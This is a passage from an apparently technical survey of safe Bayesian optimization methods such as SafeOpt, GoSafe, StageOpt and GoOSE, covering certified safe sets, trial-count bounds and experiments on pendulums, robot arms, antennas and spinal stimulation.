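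Knowing more about f lets us certify more points. Suppose we know that f is quadratic, which a polynomial kernel could express, and that the seeds are 0, 1 and 2 with values 1.8, 0.925 and 0.3. Only one parabola passes through these three points. It is below zero at 3, 4 and 5, and rises to 0.3 at 6 and 1.8 at 8. Three exact measurements therefore certify 6, 7 and 8, on the far side of an unsafe region, whereas the Lipschitz test with L = 1 certifies nothing beyond 2. In practice, noise would make this extrapolation unreliable, because an error of 0.01 in each measurement can shift the predicted value at 6 by up to 0.49.

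The kernels that engineers normally use help much less, because they assume that distant decisions are almost unrelated. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024), in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*, work out how far a GP's own lower bound can certify under such a kernel. Suppose there are N measurements with noise variance λ, the measured values have the size that the model expects, and k(x, x) = 1. If a new decision has a covariance of at most δ with every measured one, then, for small enough δ, the model's probability that it is safe is at most

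Φ( (Nδ/λ − h) / √(1 − Nδ²/λ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. As δ goes to zero, this approaches Φ(−h), which is what the model assumed before seeing any data. If the threshold is zero or higher, that is 50% at most.

The example uses ten measurements with a noise variance of 0.01, a threshold of 0, and a Matérn kernel with a length scale of about 0.13. With bounds of two standard deviations, the GP can't certify any point more than 0.56 from the nearest measurement. The function has a second safe region, but it is more than 0.7 away. The limit grows with the number of measurements, and by the same formula 100 measurements would raise it to about 0.72, so the theorem doesn't show that this region will stay out of reach forever. But the formula describes the worst case, and the GP in the example certified less than it allows.

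*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* certifies safety with the RKHS norm instead of a Lipschitz constant, and its safe region also expands in short steps. When k(x, x) = 1, no value of f can exceed the norm, so with a threshold of 0, one step never reaches a decision whose covariance with the starting point is below 0.5. For the squared exponential kernel, this limits each step to about 1.2 length scales.

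### Thin margins, unsafe gaps and early stopping

In the example with eight decisions, nothing unsafe lies between 3 and 4. Since f is 0.4 at one and 1.2 at the other, the Lipschitz condition keeps it at 0.3 or above between them. The expansion stopped because the next decision was too far away for such a thin safety margin.

A finer grid solves this. Suppose the algorithm can also try settings in between, 0.25 apart, and that f changes linearly from one whole number to the next. From decision 3, the algorithm now only has to certify 3.25. This requires a value of 0.25 at decision 3, and the value there is 0.4, which leaves 0.15 for measurement error. The whole range up to 7 is therefore reachable for any ε up to 0.15, and the benchmark f*_ε rises from 3 to 4. In general, the expansion can follow a path of neighbouring decisions if the margin f(x) − h is at least ε plus L times the spacing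 at every step.

| Spacing of the grid | Accuracy ε | L used in the certificate | Certified in the end | Best certified value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 1 | 0 to 7 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 to 3 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 3 |

In the last row, a cautious user doubles L. Every margin then certifies only half the distance, so the optimum is unreachable again, even with exact measurements.

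*Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) also notes that a denser grid improves exploration, but the number of decisions grows quickly. The finer grid has 29 settings instead of 8, and for four parameters tuned together it has about 707,000 combinations instead of 4,096. Some decisions can't be subdivided at all. For example, a stimulator can deliver 3.25 volts, but it has no electrode contact between the third and the fourth.

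If f falls below the threshold between two safe regions, a finer grid does not help. For example, suppose f takes the values 3, 2, 1, 0.2, 0.2, 1.2, 2.2 and 3.2 at the decisions 0 to 7, and falls to −0.3 halfway between 3 and 4. All eight original decisions are still safe, and 7 is still the best. But f is negative between 3.2 and 3.8, and no decision to the left of this gap can certify anything beyond 3.2, however fine the grid is. The same is true in any number of dimensions. A decision x′ certifies a ball of radius (f(x′) − h)/L, and the Lipschitz condition guarantees that every point in the ball is safe. If the ball contained a decision in a separate safe region, the whole straight line from x′ to that decision would be safe, and the regions would not be separate.

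The optimum can also lie inside the reachable set without the algorithm getting there, as happened to SAFE-UCB in the valley. The remedy is then a better rule for choosing trials, or more trials.

The right remedy depends on why the algorithm stopped expanding. If some expanders still have wide intervals, it stopped too soon. If all the intervals near the boundary are narrow, the cause may be a thin margin or an unsafe gap, and the functions f and g above show that the data aren't always enough to distinguish the two. In controlled systems, the form of the certificate may also be the cause, because the choice of Lyapunov function (an energy-like quantity used to prove stability) limits which states the certificate can cover.

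The simplest way to cross a gap is to add another seed. If a clinician could also vouch for decision 7 in the first example, its value of 4 would certify every decision down to 3. But this requires somebody to know a safe decision in each region, and often nobody knows where the other regions are.

### Interrupting a trial in time

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) crosses the gap by allowing a trial to be interrupted. SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event, with no chance to prevent harm once a decision is made. But a robot trial lasts several seconds, and a computer can monitor the robot during that time and take over before anything breaks. It may therefore be safe to start a bad policy, as long as the computer stops it early enough. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) makes a related criticism of safe Bayesian optimization in general, that it typically ignores how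 one state leads to the next.

In GoSafe, a decision is a vector a of policy parameters, such as the gains of a controller. The robot normally starts from a fixed state x₀, where a state consists of all its positions and velocities. The safety function g(a, x₀) is the smallest safety margin during the run, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. GoSafe also covers policies that take over in other states, so its certified safe set consists of pairs (a, x). If a pair is in the set, policy a is safe when it starts from state x, so it can serve as the fallback policy in that state.

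GoSafe certifies new pairs with a Lipschitz test that has one constant for the policy parameters and another for the states. It works in three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state, trying only certified policies, until it has explored the region around the seeds and found the best policy there.
2. It tests certified pairs with other starting states. The purpose is to learn from which states the robot can recover, so GoSafe measures only expanders at this stage and doesn't look for better policies.
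3. It starts a policy that it has not certified, from a state for which it has a fallback policy. If the robot comes to the border of the states from which GoSafe knows how to recover, the fallback policy takes over. If the policy finishes its run without an interruption, GoSafe adds it to the certified safe set.

A policy that finishes its run may lie in a new safe region, far from the others. GoSafe then returns to the first two stages to explore around it. It doesn't permanently reject interrupted policies, because an interruption only shows that the robot reached the edge of the states for which GoSafe had a certified fallback. When the set of recoverable states grows, GoSafe checks whether it would still have interrupted those policies, and may try some of them again. It learns the recoverable states before the global search because, if it had learned only a few, it would have to interrupt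 nearly every uncertified policy.

GoSafe's safety guarantee is as strong as SafeOpt's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robot satisfies all the constraints at every moment of every trial. GoSafe also converges to within ε of the best policy in a larger reachable set, which includes policies whose runs stay away from the border of the recoverable states. This set contains the best safe policy overall if a run of that policy from x₀ never touches the border of the largest set of states that GoSafe can learn to recover from. Otherwise, that policy may stay out of reach. For example, the best policy for balancing a pole might briefly swing it through a position from which no known policy could recover. GoSafe would interrupt that policy every time, even though it would have succeeded.

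GoSafe makes several assumptions that SafeOpt doesn't. The next state must depend only on the current state and the control input, someone has to supply a Lipschitz constant for the starting state, and a sensor has to monitor the state throughout the run. Learning the recoverable states also requires putting the robot into various starting states. Above all, danger must develop slowly enough for a fallback policy to prevent harm. This is plausible for a robot arm moving towards a wall, but not for a brain stimulator if a single strong pulse can set off a seizure.

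### The pendulum experiment

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole hinged to the arm has to stay upright. The algorithm tuned two feedback gains, one for the pole's angle and one for the arm's, and both angles had to stay within 90 degrees. The computer received measurements 50 times a second, compared with the 1,000 typical in robotics, which left less time to intervene.

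The algorithm ran ordinary SafeOpt for 20 trials, which gave the best controller that SafeOpt could find. It then used 100 trials to learn which states it could recover from. In the global search that followed, it interrupted most trials because the pendulum had come too close to the border. Eventually one trial led to a second safe region, which the algorithm explored with SafeOpt. The pole never fell, even when Baumann and colleagues repeated the experiment.

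After well over 100 extra trials, the best controller in the second region was only slightly better than the best in the first. The theorems also don't cover this experiment, because Baumann and colleagues fixed the width of the confidence bounds, ended the second stage after a set number of trials, and searched for new regions only from the normal starting state.

Baumann and colleagues also ran a common alternative called expected improvement with constraints, which discourages unsafe trials but does not forbid them. It found a similar optimum after 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and after 18 trials with 7 failures in another. It was helped to search faster by its model's longer length scale for the gains. The pendulum survived these failures, but they point out that a more fragile robot would have suffered severe damage.

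### Fallback policies from ordinary runs

GoSafe needs a grid of states as well as a grid of policies, which is impractical for most robots and already difficult when the state has more than three dimensions. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) removes the stage that tests different starting states. It uses the fact that if policy a is safe from x₀, it is also safe from every state the robot passes through during the run, because the rest of the run doesn't depend on how the robot reached that state. A single safe run with 100 state measurements therefore gives 100 states with a known fallback policy, without extra trials.

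During a risky trial, the algorithm compares the robot's current state x with all the recorded pairs of a policy aₛ and a state xₛ. It lets the trial continue only if, for at least one pair,

ℓ(aₛ) − Lₓ(‖x − xₛ‖ + Ξ) ≥ 0

for every constraint. Here ℓ(aₛ) is the certified lower bound on the policy's safety margin, Lₓ is the Lipschitz constant for the starting state, and Ξ is the furthest that the state can move between two measurements. For example, suppose a recorded policy has a certified margin of 0.5, Lₓ is 2 and Ξ is 0.05. The trial may then continue anywhere within 0.2 of the recorded state.

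The term Ξ accounts for the delay before the next measurement. If the test passes at one measurement and fails at the next, the state has moved by at most Ξ in between, so the recorded policy can still recover. Without this term, the algorithm might detect the danger too late to recover.

This also requires that Ξ be known, which Sukhija and colleagues admit can be hard to estimate, and that safety depend on the worst moment of the run. A limit on total energy use would not qualify, because a run could exceed it even if the risky policy and the fallback policy each stayed below it.

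GoSafeOpt finds the best safe policy, to within ε, if that policy's region contains a policy whose run stays close to recorded states and from which ordinary expansion leads to the optimum. Sukhija and colleagues say that many practical problems satisfy this condition, because good policies tend to pass through states similar to those that other safe policies visit. Their observation is about typical robots, and nobody can check in advance whether it holds for a particular one.

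GoSafeOpt was tested on a robot arm with seven joints, mostly in simulation. In the first task, the arm had to reach a target position, and the algorithm tuned two parameters in 20 runs of 200 trials each. A grid search, which would have been too dangerous on a real arm, had shown two separate safe regions. SafeOpt barely improved on the initial policy, while GoSafeOpt reached the other region and came within 0.007 of the best value from the grid search. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, compared with 100% for SafeOpt. GoSafeOpt's few failures happened during its SafeOpt-like local stage, so the interruptions did not cause them.

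In the second task, the simulated arm had to follow a path, and the algorithm tuned four parameters. Expected improvement with constraints performed about as well as GoSafeOpt but made more than 15 unsafe trials on average, while GoSafeOpt made none in 20 runs.

On the real arm, Sukhija and colleagues tuned three gains for following a path past a wall, with 50 trials in each of three runs. Some uncertified policies drove the arm towards the wall, but a fallback policy turned it away and there were no collisions. The controller GoSafeOpt found was better than the one found by a version of SafeOpt designed for larger numbers of parameters, and it tracked the path more accurately than the manufacturer's settings. Sukhija and colleagues could not prove that this task had separate safe regions, so the improvement might have come from jumping ahead within one region that SafeOpt would have explored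 more slowly.

In these experiments, the algorithm switched between local and global search after a limited number of trials, even if the local search had not finished. Switching early does not by itself remove the guarantee of finding the optimum, but Sukhija and colleagues also capped the total number of trials, which does. Under a cap, the balance between local and global trials matters. On a small artificial problem with two safe regions, alternating one local trial with up to ten global ones left the algorithm stuck at a poor policy. Five local trials at a time worked better than ten because the algorithm discovered the better region sooner.

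### Data from a related task

Interruption doesn't help if the harm is immediate, but information about a distant region can also come from another task. An engineer calibrating a new engine may have plenty of data from an older one, or from a simulator in which nothing can break. Li and colleagues use such data, which comes from what they call the source task, to certify decisions in the new task, which they call the target task.

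Their most successful model treats the target function as the source function plus a difference, each with its own GP. Suppose the source data show that the source function equals 1 at some distant decision. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, the target function's lower bound there is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. With a safety threshold of 0, the algorithm may try this decision even though it has no target measurements nearby and an unsafe gap lies in between. If the standard deviation were 0.6, the lower bound would be −0.2 and the decision would stay forbidden. The algorithm estimates this standard deviation from the data, so the safety certificate depends on that estimate.

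Li and colleagues tested the idea on active learning, where the aim is to learn the function accurately throughout its safe region instead of finding its maximum. The certificates work the same way for both. On random functions of two variables, with 250 source measurements and 100 trials on the target, the algorithm visited 2.8 separate safe regions on average. An ordinary GP without source data visited 1.3, so it also sometimes crossed a gap between regions. On the Branin function, a standard test problem, the algorithm found both safe regions in every run and the ordinary GP found only one.

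These conditions were favourable because Li and colleagues kept only test problems in which the target had at least two separate safe regions, each with a safe counterpart in the source task. They also tested the algorithm on real measurements from two related engines, with 13 input variables. It explored the safe region with far fewer trials than the ordinary GP, but nobody could count how many separate parts that region had.

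On the engine data, a more flexible model of how the two tasks are related was overconfident at first and classified too many unsafe decisions as safe. It improved only after Li and colleagues refitted it for the second time, at trial 100. They suspect the model had too many parameters for the amount of data. If the two tasks are unrelated, they expect the method to match an ordinary GP at best, and to fit the data poorly if the kernel can't represent unrelated tasks. A poor fit is a safety problem because the first trial in a new region relies almost entirely on the source data.

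*Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2023) addresses this weakness by treating the correlation between the tasks as unknown. It uses a probability distribution over the possible correlations to derive confidence bounds that still guarantee safety with high probability. Computing this distribution makes each trial take twice as long as in a simple two-task method, but in simulations the algorithm found better solutions in fewer trials and less total time than the methods it was compared with. The user still has to specify beforehand which correlations are plausible, but no longer has to commit to a single value.

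## How many measurements the expansion takes

SafeOpt's optimality guarantee is only useful to someone tuning a drone or a stimulator if the number of trials is small enough to carry out. Sui and colleagues give an explicit limit. SafeOpt needs at most t* trials, where t* is the smallest whole number with

t* / (β² γ) ≥ C₁ (|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1) / ε², where C₁ = 8 / ln(1 + 1/λ).

Here |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of decisions that exact measurements could certify from the seed set, and λ is the noise variance. As before, β is the width of the confidence bounds in standard deviations and γ is the information gain, both taken at trial t*. (Sui and colleagues use the letter β for the squared width, so their formula has β in place of β².)

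### Where the limit comes from

Berkenkamp and colleagues give the full proof. It divides the run into stages, each lasting until the certified safe set changes.

Because the intervals only narrow and no new expanders or potential maximizers appear within a stage, the widest interval, which is the one SafeOpt measures, never gets wider. An interval at a decision with standard deviation σ is at most 2βσ wide, and measuring there gives ½ ln(1 + σ²/λ) of information. If k(x, x) is at most 1, it follows that

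(width)² ≤ C₁ β² × (information from that trial).

The information from all the trials adds up to at most γ. After N trials in one stage, the width w of the widest interval therefore satisfies N w² ≤ C₁β²γ, so w is at most ε once N reaches C₁β²γ/ε².

At that point, either the certified safe set grows or the expansion is complete. Suppose a certified decision x could certify a new decision x′ even if the value at x were ε lower, so that f(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. The upper bound at x is at least f(x), so x is an expander, and its interval is at most ε wide. Its lower bound is then at least f(x) − ε, which is enough to certify x′. If no such pair exists, SafeOpt has certified the whole reachable set. The best certified decision is always a potential maximizer, so its lower bound is also within ε of its true value. SafeOpt adopts the decision with the highest lower bound, so the value of that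 decision is at most ε below the best certified value.

Every stage except the last adds at least one decision to the certified set, and valid bounds never certify anything outside R̄₀(S₀). So there are at most |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1 stages, and multiplying this by the maximum length of a stage gives the theorem.

### From the formula to a number of trials

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so λ = 0.01, and we want an accuracy of ε = 0.1 with 100 reachable decisions. Then C₁ is 1.73, and t* is about 17,500 β²γ. For illustration, let γ stay at 5, δ be 0.05 and the RKHS norm be at most 2.

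| How the user sets the bounds | β | t* |
|---|---|---|
| Formula of Sui and colleagues (2015) | about 7,000 | about 4 × 10¹² |
| Formula of Berkenkamp and colleagues | 3.2 | about 900,000 |
| Two standard deviations (no guarantee) | 2 | about 350,000 |

The second row uses β = B + 4R √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)), where B is the limit on the norm and R is the size of the noise. This formula has a 4 where the earlier version has √2, but it doesn't require λ to be at least 1. With the earlier version and λ = 1, t* is about 3.4 million.

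At five seconds per flight, a drone would have to fly continuously for 52 days to complete the 900,000 trials in the second row, and for nearly 700,000 years for those in the first row.

These figures are too low, because γ doesn't stay at 5. Measuring a single decision 900,000 times already gives 9.2 units of information. Letting γ grow with t raises the second row to about 2 million if the values of all 100 decisions are perfectly correlated, and to 4.6 billion if they are independent.

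Experiments use far fewer measurements. Sui and colleagues ran SafeOpt for 100 trials in one test and up to 300 in another. In a one-dimensional example they plot, the certified safe set was close to the whole reachable set after 100 trials. Berkenkamp and colleagues stopped tuning their first drone controller after 30 trials.

There is no contradiction, because t* is an upper bound. The search is over by t* for every function that meets the assumptions, but it may finish sooner for all of them.

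Much of the gap comes from the proof, which allows every stage to use up the full γ, although all the stages together can only gain γ once. Counting over the whole run gives a much better limit. At most C₁β²γ/ε² trials can have an interval wider than ε. In any other trial, all the relevant intervals are already narrow enough, so either the certified safe set is about to grow or the search is finished. This can happen at most |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1 times. We can therefore add the number of reachable decisions instead of multiplying by it:

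t ≤ C₁β²γ/ε² + |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1.

In the second row, this lowers the limit from about 900,000 trials to about 9,000.

Experimenters also accept less than the theorem guarantees. With β = 3.2 and the noise in the example, narrowing the interval at just one decision to 0.1 takes 41 measurements. Someone who stops after 30 flights may have found a good controller, but has not ruled out a better one. Experimenters also use narrower bounds than the theorem requires. Berkenkamp and colleagues mention one way to narrow the bounds without losing the safety guarantee, which is to replace γ in the formula for β with the information the measurements have provided so far.

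### More parameters

A measurement mostly improves the model's predictions for decisions within about one length scale of the measured one. In the first drone experiment, the range of each of the two gains was 14 length scales wide, which makes 14 × 14 = 196 patches one length scale wide. Four gains with the same range would make 14⁴ = 38,416 patches.

Adding parameters increases both the number of reachable decisions and γ in the theorem. With 50 values per parameter, a grid has 2,500 decisions for two parameters and 6.25 million for four. The original bound grows in proportion to the number of reachable decisions, while the additive version includes that number only as a separate term added to the rest of the bound.

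The growth of γ is harder to avoid. For a Matérn kernel in d dimensions, γ grows roughly as t^(d/(2ν + d)), according to a bound quoted in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024). Since β² grows about as fast as γ, the left side of the theorem behaves like t/γ². The drone experiments used a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2. For two parameters, γ then grows as t^(2/5), and t/γ² grows only as t^(1/5). Halving ε therefore multiplies t* by about 1,000, compared with 4 if β and γ were constant.

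With three parameters, γ grows as t^½, so t/γ² stops growing. A finite t* still exists because γ eventually grows only logarithmically with t on a finite grid, but the size of t* then depends on how many decisions the grid has. Losalka and Scarlett point to confidence bounds from 2023 that avoid the corresponding problem for cumulative regret.

Berkenkamp and colleagues describe their algorithm as mostly suitable for problems with few parameters. They explain that with many parameters, choosing the next trial takes too much computation and a suitable GP is hard to specify beforehand.

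### Thin margins

Expansion is slow wherever the function is only just high enough to certify the next decision. In the earlier example, decision 3 had a value of 0.4, which left a slack of 0.15 for measurement error on a grid with a spacing of 0.25. If the algorithm measures only at decision 3, about 4β²λ/(slack)² measurements guarantee a narrow enough interval there. The numbers below are for β = 3.2 and λ = 0.01.

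| Slack | Measurements needed for one step |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 |
| 0.15 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 164 |
| 0.01 | about 4,100 |

A spacing of 0.1 would raise the slack at decision 3 to 0.3, so each step would need fewer measurements, but the expansion would take more steps.

A better algorithm could reduce the number of measurements only by a constant factor. To distinguish two values that differ by m when the noise has standard deviation R, any method needs a number of measurements proportional to (R/m)². Losalka and Scarlett argue that no safe algorithm can have a useful regret guarantee without some assumption about margins. They use the extreme case of a flat safety function that lies just inside the threshold. The closer the function is to the threshold, the more measurements it takes to find out how far the algorithm can safely go, and this number has no upper limit.

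For more general problems, the minimum number of measurements is less clear. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) proves a lower bound on the measurements needed to identify the best safe option from a list. Its algorithm comes close to this bound but doesn't match it. The paper suggests that the bound is too low because it only counts the measurements needed to verify the right answer. A learner that doesn't yet know the answer must also decide which options to examine first, and a poor order can require many more measurements. The paper conjectures that a different proof technique would give a bound close to what its algorithm achieves. Order matters even more in SafeOpt, where one decision may have to be measured many times before the next is allowed.

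### Borrowing measurements from other learners

Starting with data from other conditions can save trials. When Berkenkamp and colleagues raised the drone's speed step by step, data from slower flights helped at higher speeds. Their theorem for this case does not account for that help. Flights at other speeds affect it only by increasing β, which raises the bound on the number of trials at any one speed. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the bound conservative.

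*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Castell Blasco and Bouton, 2026) shares data between antennas in a mobile network. Its algorithm, CoSBO, tunes an antenna's tilt while keeping enough users above a minimum signal strength. Evaluating one setting can take a day. A new antenna has no tilt data, so CoSBO compares it with other antennas on a different parameter, the horizontal width of the beam, and picks the antenna whose results correlate best with the new one's. It then takes ten tilt data points from that antenna's model, adds them to the new antenna's GP and runs SafeOpt-MC. The GP uses the degree of correlation as an extra input, which gives borrowed data less weight than the new antenna's own measurements.

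Castell Blasco and Bouton tested this on 15 simulated networks, with ten starting points each and 60 trials per run. For tilt, CoSBO reached the best value about seven trials earlier than SafeOpt-MC, which could save a week in a real network. For beam width, the two algorithms performed similarly, though CoSBO was slightly ahead on average in the early trials. When the researchers chose the least correlated antennas as partners, CoSBO did about as well as SafeOpt-MC.

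These results measure how quickly the algorithms found good settings, not how often they broke the coverage limit. Violations matter here because CoSBO also uses borrowed data to certify settings as safe. In one example, it used that data to certify three separate regions before the new antenna had explored any of them. If the other antenna's coverage differs more than the model predicts, some of those settings may be unsafe. CoSBO doesn't yet require a minimum correlation, although Castell Blasco and Bouton suggest adding one. They also scaled all the data using the true minimum and maximum of each function, which they knew only because the networks were simulated.

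### A large seed set instead of many steps

With a rich enough seed set, an algorithm can skip the gradual expansion. SGP-UCB, the algorithm in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, first measures randomly chosen seeds for T′ trials. It then behaves like GP-UCB, but chooses only from decisions whose GP lower bound is above the threshold. The first phase must be long enough to certify the best decision, assuming that this decision is safe by a margin of at least ε. For safety functions that a finite number of coefficients can describe, such as linear ones, this usually takes

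T′ = 8λβ² / (κε²)

trials, where κ measures how well the seeds cover the directions in which the function can vary. Here β contains no γ, because the method assumes that the functions really are random draws from the GP.

Suppose the safety function is linear in two parameters and the seeds are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then κ is ½. If there are 100 decisions and 10,000 trials in total, and the noise, ε and δ are the same as before, β² is about 54 and the first phase takes about 870 trials. If the seeds are instead (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), κ is 100 times smaller and the first phase must be about 100 times longer, because small errors near the origin become large errors further out.

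For the squared exponential kernel, the obstacle becomes the number of seeds required, which grows like (d + ln(T/ε))^d, where T is the total number of trials. With T = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 180 for two parameters and 58,000 for four, before any constant factor. Losalka and Scarlett conclude that expanding in one go suits only functions that have finitely many coefficients or are extremely smooth.

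In return, SGP-UCB guarantees a cumulative regret of at most a constant times T′, which covers the exploration phase, plus √(C₁Tβ²γ). The average regret per trial therefore goes to zero for the kernels whose γ grows slowly.

The paper compared the algorithms over 500 trials on artificial problems with 100 decisions. When the seed set was large, SGP-UCB had lower regret than SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt, which finishes expanding before it starts optimizing. SGP-UCB did poorly with a small seed set, and StageOpt did comparatively well with one of intermediate size. A version of SGP-UCB without the first phase hardly expanded the safe region, and its regret grew almost in proportion to the number of trials.

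Even here, the theoretical T′ was not used. The first phase ended when the safe region had not grown for 20 trials, or after 100 trials at the latest. According to the paper, the guarantees for all such algorithms have loose constants, which makes it hard to compare the algorithms on theory alone.

### When more of something is always riskier

Losalka and Scarlett get a regret guarantee by assuming instead that risk always rises with one parameter, s. In a trial of a drug combination, s could be the dose of one drug, because toxicity usually rises with the dose. The benefit need not rise too, and may peak at a medium dose. They also assume that s = 0 is safe whatever the other parameters are.

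Under these assumptions, the safe doses for each setting of the other parameters form a single interval starting at zero. The algorithm, M-SafeOpt, only has to find where each interval ends, and it can calculate whether searching further is worthwhile. For example, suppose that toxicity rises by at least 0.5 per unit of s, and that its confidence interval at the highest certified dose is 0.1 wide, with its upper end at the safety limit. The highest safe dose is then at most 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 units higher. If the benefit can rise by at most 2 per unit, a higher safe dose can add at most 0.4. M-SafeOpt doesn't expand there if the benefit with that gain still could not beat the best certified combination. It also drops a setting of the other parameters if no dose could make it competitive.

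This links the cost of expansion to the regret. Let L_f be the fastest rate at which the benefit can rise with s, and L′_g the slowest rate at which the toxicity must rise. The cumulative regret is then at most of the order of

(1 + L_f/L′_g) (β_g √(Tγ_g) + β_f √(Tγ_f)),

where the subscripts f and g stand for the benefit and the toxicity. If toxicity barely rises with the dose, L′_g is close to zero and the bound becomes useless, as in the case of the flat safety function.

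In a simulated trial with two drugs, M-SafeOpt's average regret kept falling over 80 rounds, and it tried no unsafe doses. SafeOpt-MC also found good doses, but along the way it kept giving simulated patients poor combinations near the safety limit, because it expands without checking whether there is anything to gain. The measurements in this test had no noise, and Losalka and Scarlett calculated L_f and L′_g from the true functions, which a real trial could not do. When they used more cautious values, M-SafeOpt learned more slowly. On a noisy pendulum task, M-SafeOpt did about as well as SafeOpt-MC.

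Losalka and Scarlett think that without this kind of structure, SafeOpt has to explore the whole reachable set, because it can't predict which part will lead to the best decision.

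## Expanding only where the goal requires it

SafeOpt chooses among expanders only by the width of their intervals, regardless of whether a good decision could lie beyond them, so it gradually explores the whole edge of the certified safe set. With one parameter, the edge is two end points. With two, a certified square of 15 × 15 settings has 56 settings on its edge, and with three, a cube of 15 × 15 × 15 has 1,178.

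For example, suppose the decisions are the integers from −6 to 6. A separate function q must stay at or above 0, its Lipschitz constant is 1, and the certified safe set runs from −2 to 2. The bounds on q are 0.5 and 2.5 at decision −2, and 0.4 and 2.2 at decision 2. No other certified decision has an upper bound high enough to certify anything new. The model of the objective f already rules out a good decision on the left, but decision 5 could be the best. If all other intervals are narrower, SafeOpt measures −2 next. The result may certify −3 and −4, even though the model of f has already ruled them out as good decisions.

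### Expanding first, optimizing afterwards

StageOpt (Sui et al., 2018) still expands the safe region in every direction, but it finishes expanding before it starts to optimize. In its first stage it ignores the utility f and measures the expander with the widest interval for any safety function. Once all these intervals are narrower than ε, it switches to GP-UCB, choosing only from certified decisions.

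StageOpt therefore never has to compare uncertainty about safety with uncertainty about utility, so the two can be in different units. A clinician can ask the patient only about comfort in the first stage and use any optimizer in the second, including one that learns from comparisons between pairs of treatments.

The guarantee also has two parts. With high probability, every trial is safe and the first stage certifies the whole reachable set, within a number of trials that has the same form as SafeOpt's limit. The second stage then finds a decision within ζ of the best one in that set after at most Y trials, where Y is the smallest whole number with

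(4√2 / √Y) · (B√γ + R√(2γ(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))) ≤ ζ.

Here γ is the information gain after Y trials. The limit for the first stage has the number of reachable decisions as a factor, but this one doesn't, so expansion accounts for most of the total limit on trials when the reachable set is large.

Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on random functions over a 25 × 25 grid, with 100 trials per run. They ended StageOpt's first stage when the certified safe set had not grown for 10 trials, or after 80 trials at the latest. StageOpt expanded at least as fast as SafeOpt and tended to find good decisions sooner, although the two performed similarly in the simplest setting, which had one safety function.

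The researchers also used StageOpt to choose spinal stimulation for a tetraplegic patient who was practising gripping. Over 10 weeks and 564 trials, the algorithm chose patterns for a 32-channel electrode, learning from comparisons between patterns. They searched exhaustively over a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes for each pattern. StageOpt tried no unsafe patterns, and after about 400 trials its choices were clearly better than the physician's best pattern.

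With one patient and no competing algorithm, the study provides little evidence of how efficient StageOpt is. StageOpt's model also assumes that the patient's response stays the same over time, so some of the improvement could have come from ten weeks of rehabilitation. The physicians were confident that the algorithm had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, more than half of the total.

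*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* raises a similar objection to ActSafe, an algorithm that learns whole policies. ActSafe explores without regard to reward, so it may perform poorly while learning. SOOPER, the paper's own algorithm, pursues a single objective instead.

### Letting the optimizer choose a target

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) plots a run in which StageOpt keeps measuring near the safety threshold even though the best decision is already in the certified safe set. The paper's alternative, GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), is an add-on for optimizers that do not account for safety. The optimizer proposes a decision, and GoOSE determines whether it is safe.

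To do this, GoOSE maintains two sets. It computes the certified safe set with a pessimistic operator, which takes a set S and returns

pₜ(S) = all x in D for which ℓₜ(z) − L·d(x, z) ≥ 0 for some z in S.

This is SafeOpt's certification test with a threshold of 0. The optimistic operator uses the upper bound instead:

oₜ(S) = all x in D for which uₜ(z) − L·d(x, z) − ε ≥ 0 for some z in S.

GoOSE applies each operator repeatedly, starting from the previous certified safe set, until the result stops growing. The pessimistic operator gives the new certified safe set, and the optimistic operator gives the optimistic safe set, which contains every decision that GoOSE might still be able to certify. Subtracting ε excludes decisions that GoOSE could certify only by measuring more accurately than the user asked for. In problems where an agent moves between states, both sets also exclude states from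 which it could not return safely.

The algorithm then runs in a loop:

1. The optimizer proposes a target from the optimistic safe set. If the target is already in the certified safe set, the optimizer may try it.
2. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the uncertified decisions in the optimistic safe set by how useful they are for reaching the target. One possible ranking uses the cheapest path from each decision to the target that stays inside the optimistic safe set.
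3. GoOSE looks for the highest-ranked decision that a single certified decision could certify if its value equalled its upper bound. It considers only certified decisions whose intervals are still wider than ε, and measures the most uncertain one that qualifies.
4. It updates both sets. If the target is now certified, the optimizer may try it. If the target has dropped out of the optimistic safe set, the optimizer must propose another. Otherwise, GoOSE returns to step 2.

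In the example with the integers, let ε be 0.1 and suppose the optimizer proposes decision 5. The upper bound of 2.2 at decision 2 puts 3 and 4 in the optimistic safe set. If the upper bound at 4 is 2, then 5 is also in the set. No certified decision could certify 5 directly, but 2 could certify 4, so GoOSE measures 2 rather than −2. If the measurements raise the lower bound at 2 to 2 or more, they certify 3 and 4, and the search can continue. If they lower the upper bound at 2 below 1.1, nothing to the right of 2 remains in the optimistic safe set, and the optimizer has to give up on 5.

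*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) uses a similar rule in environments where actions have partly random outcomes. It ranks uncertified states by how much they could reveal about the way to the target, then measures certified states near the highest-ranked ones.

### How much GoOSE saves

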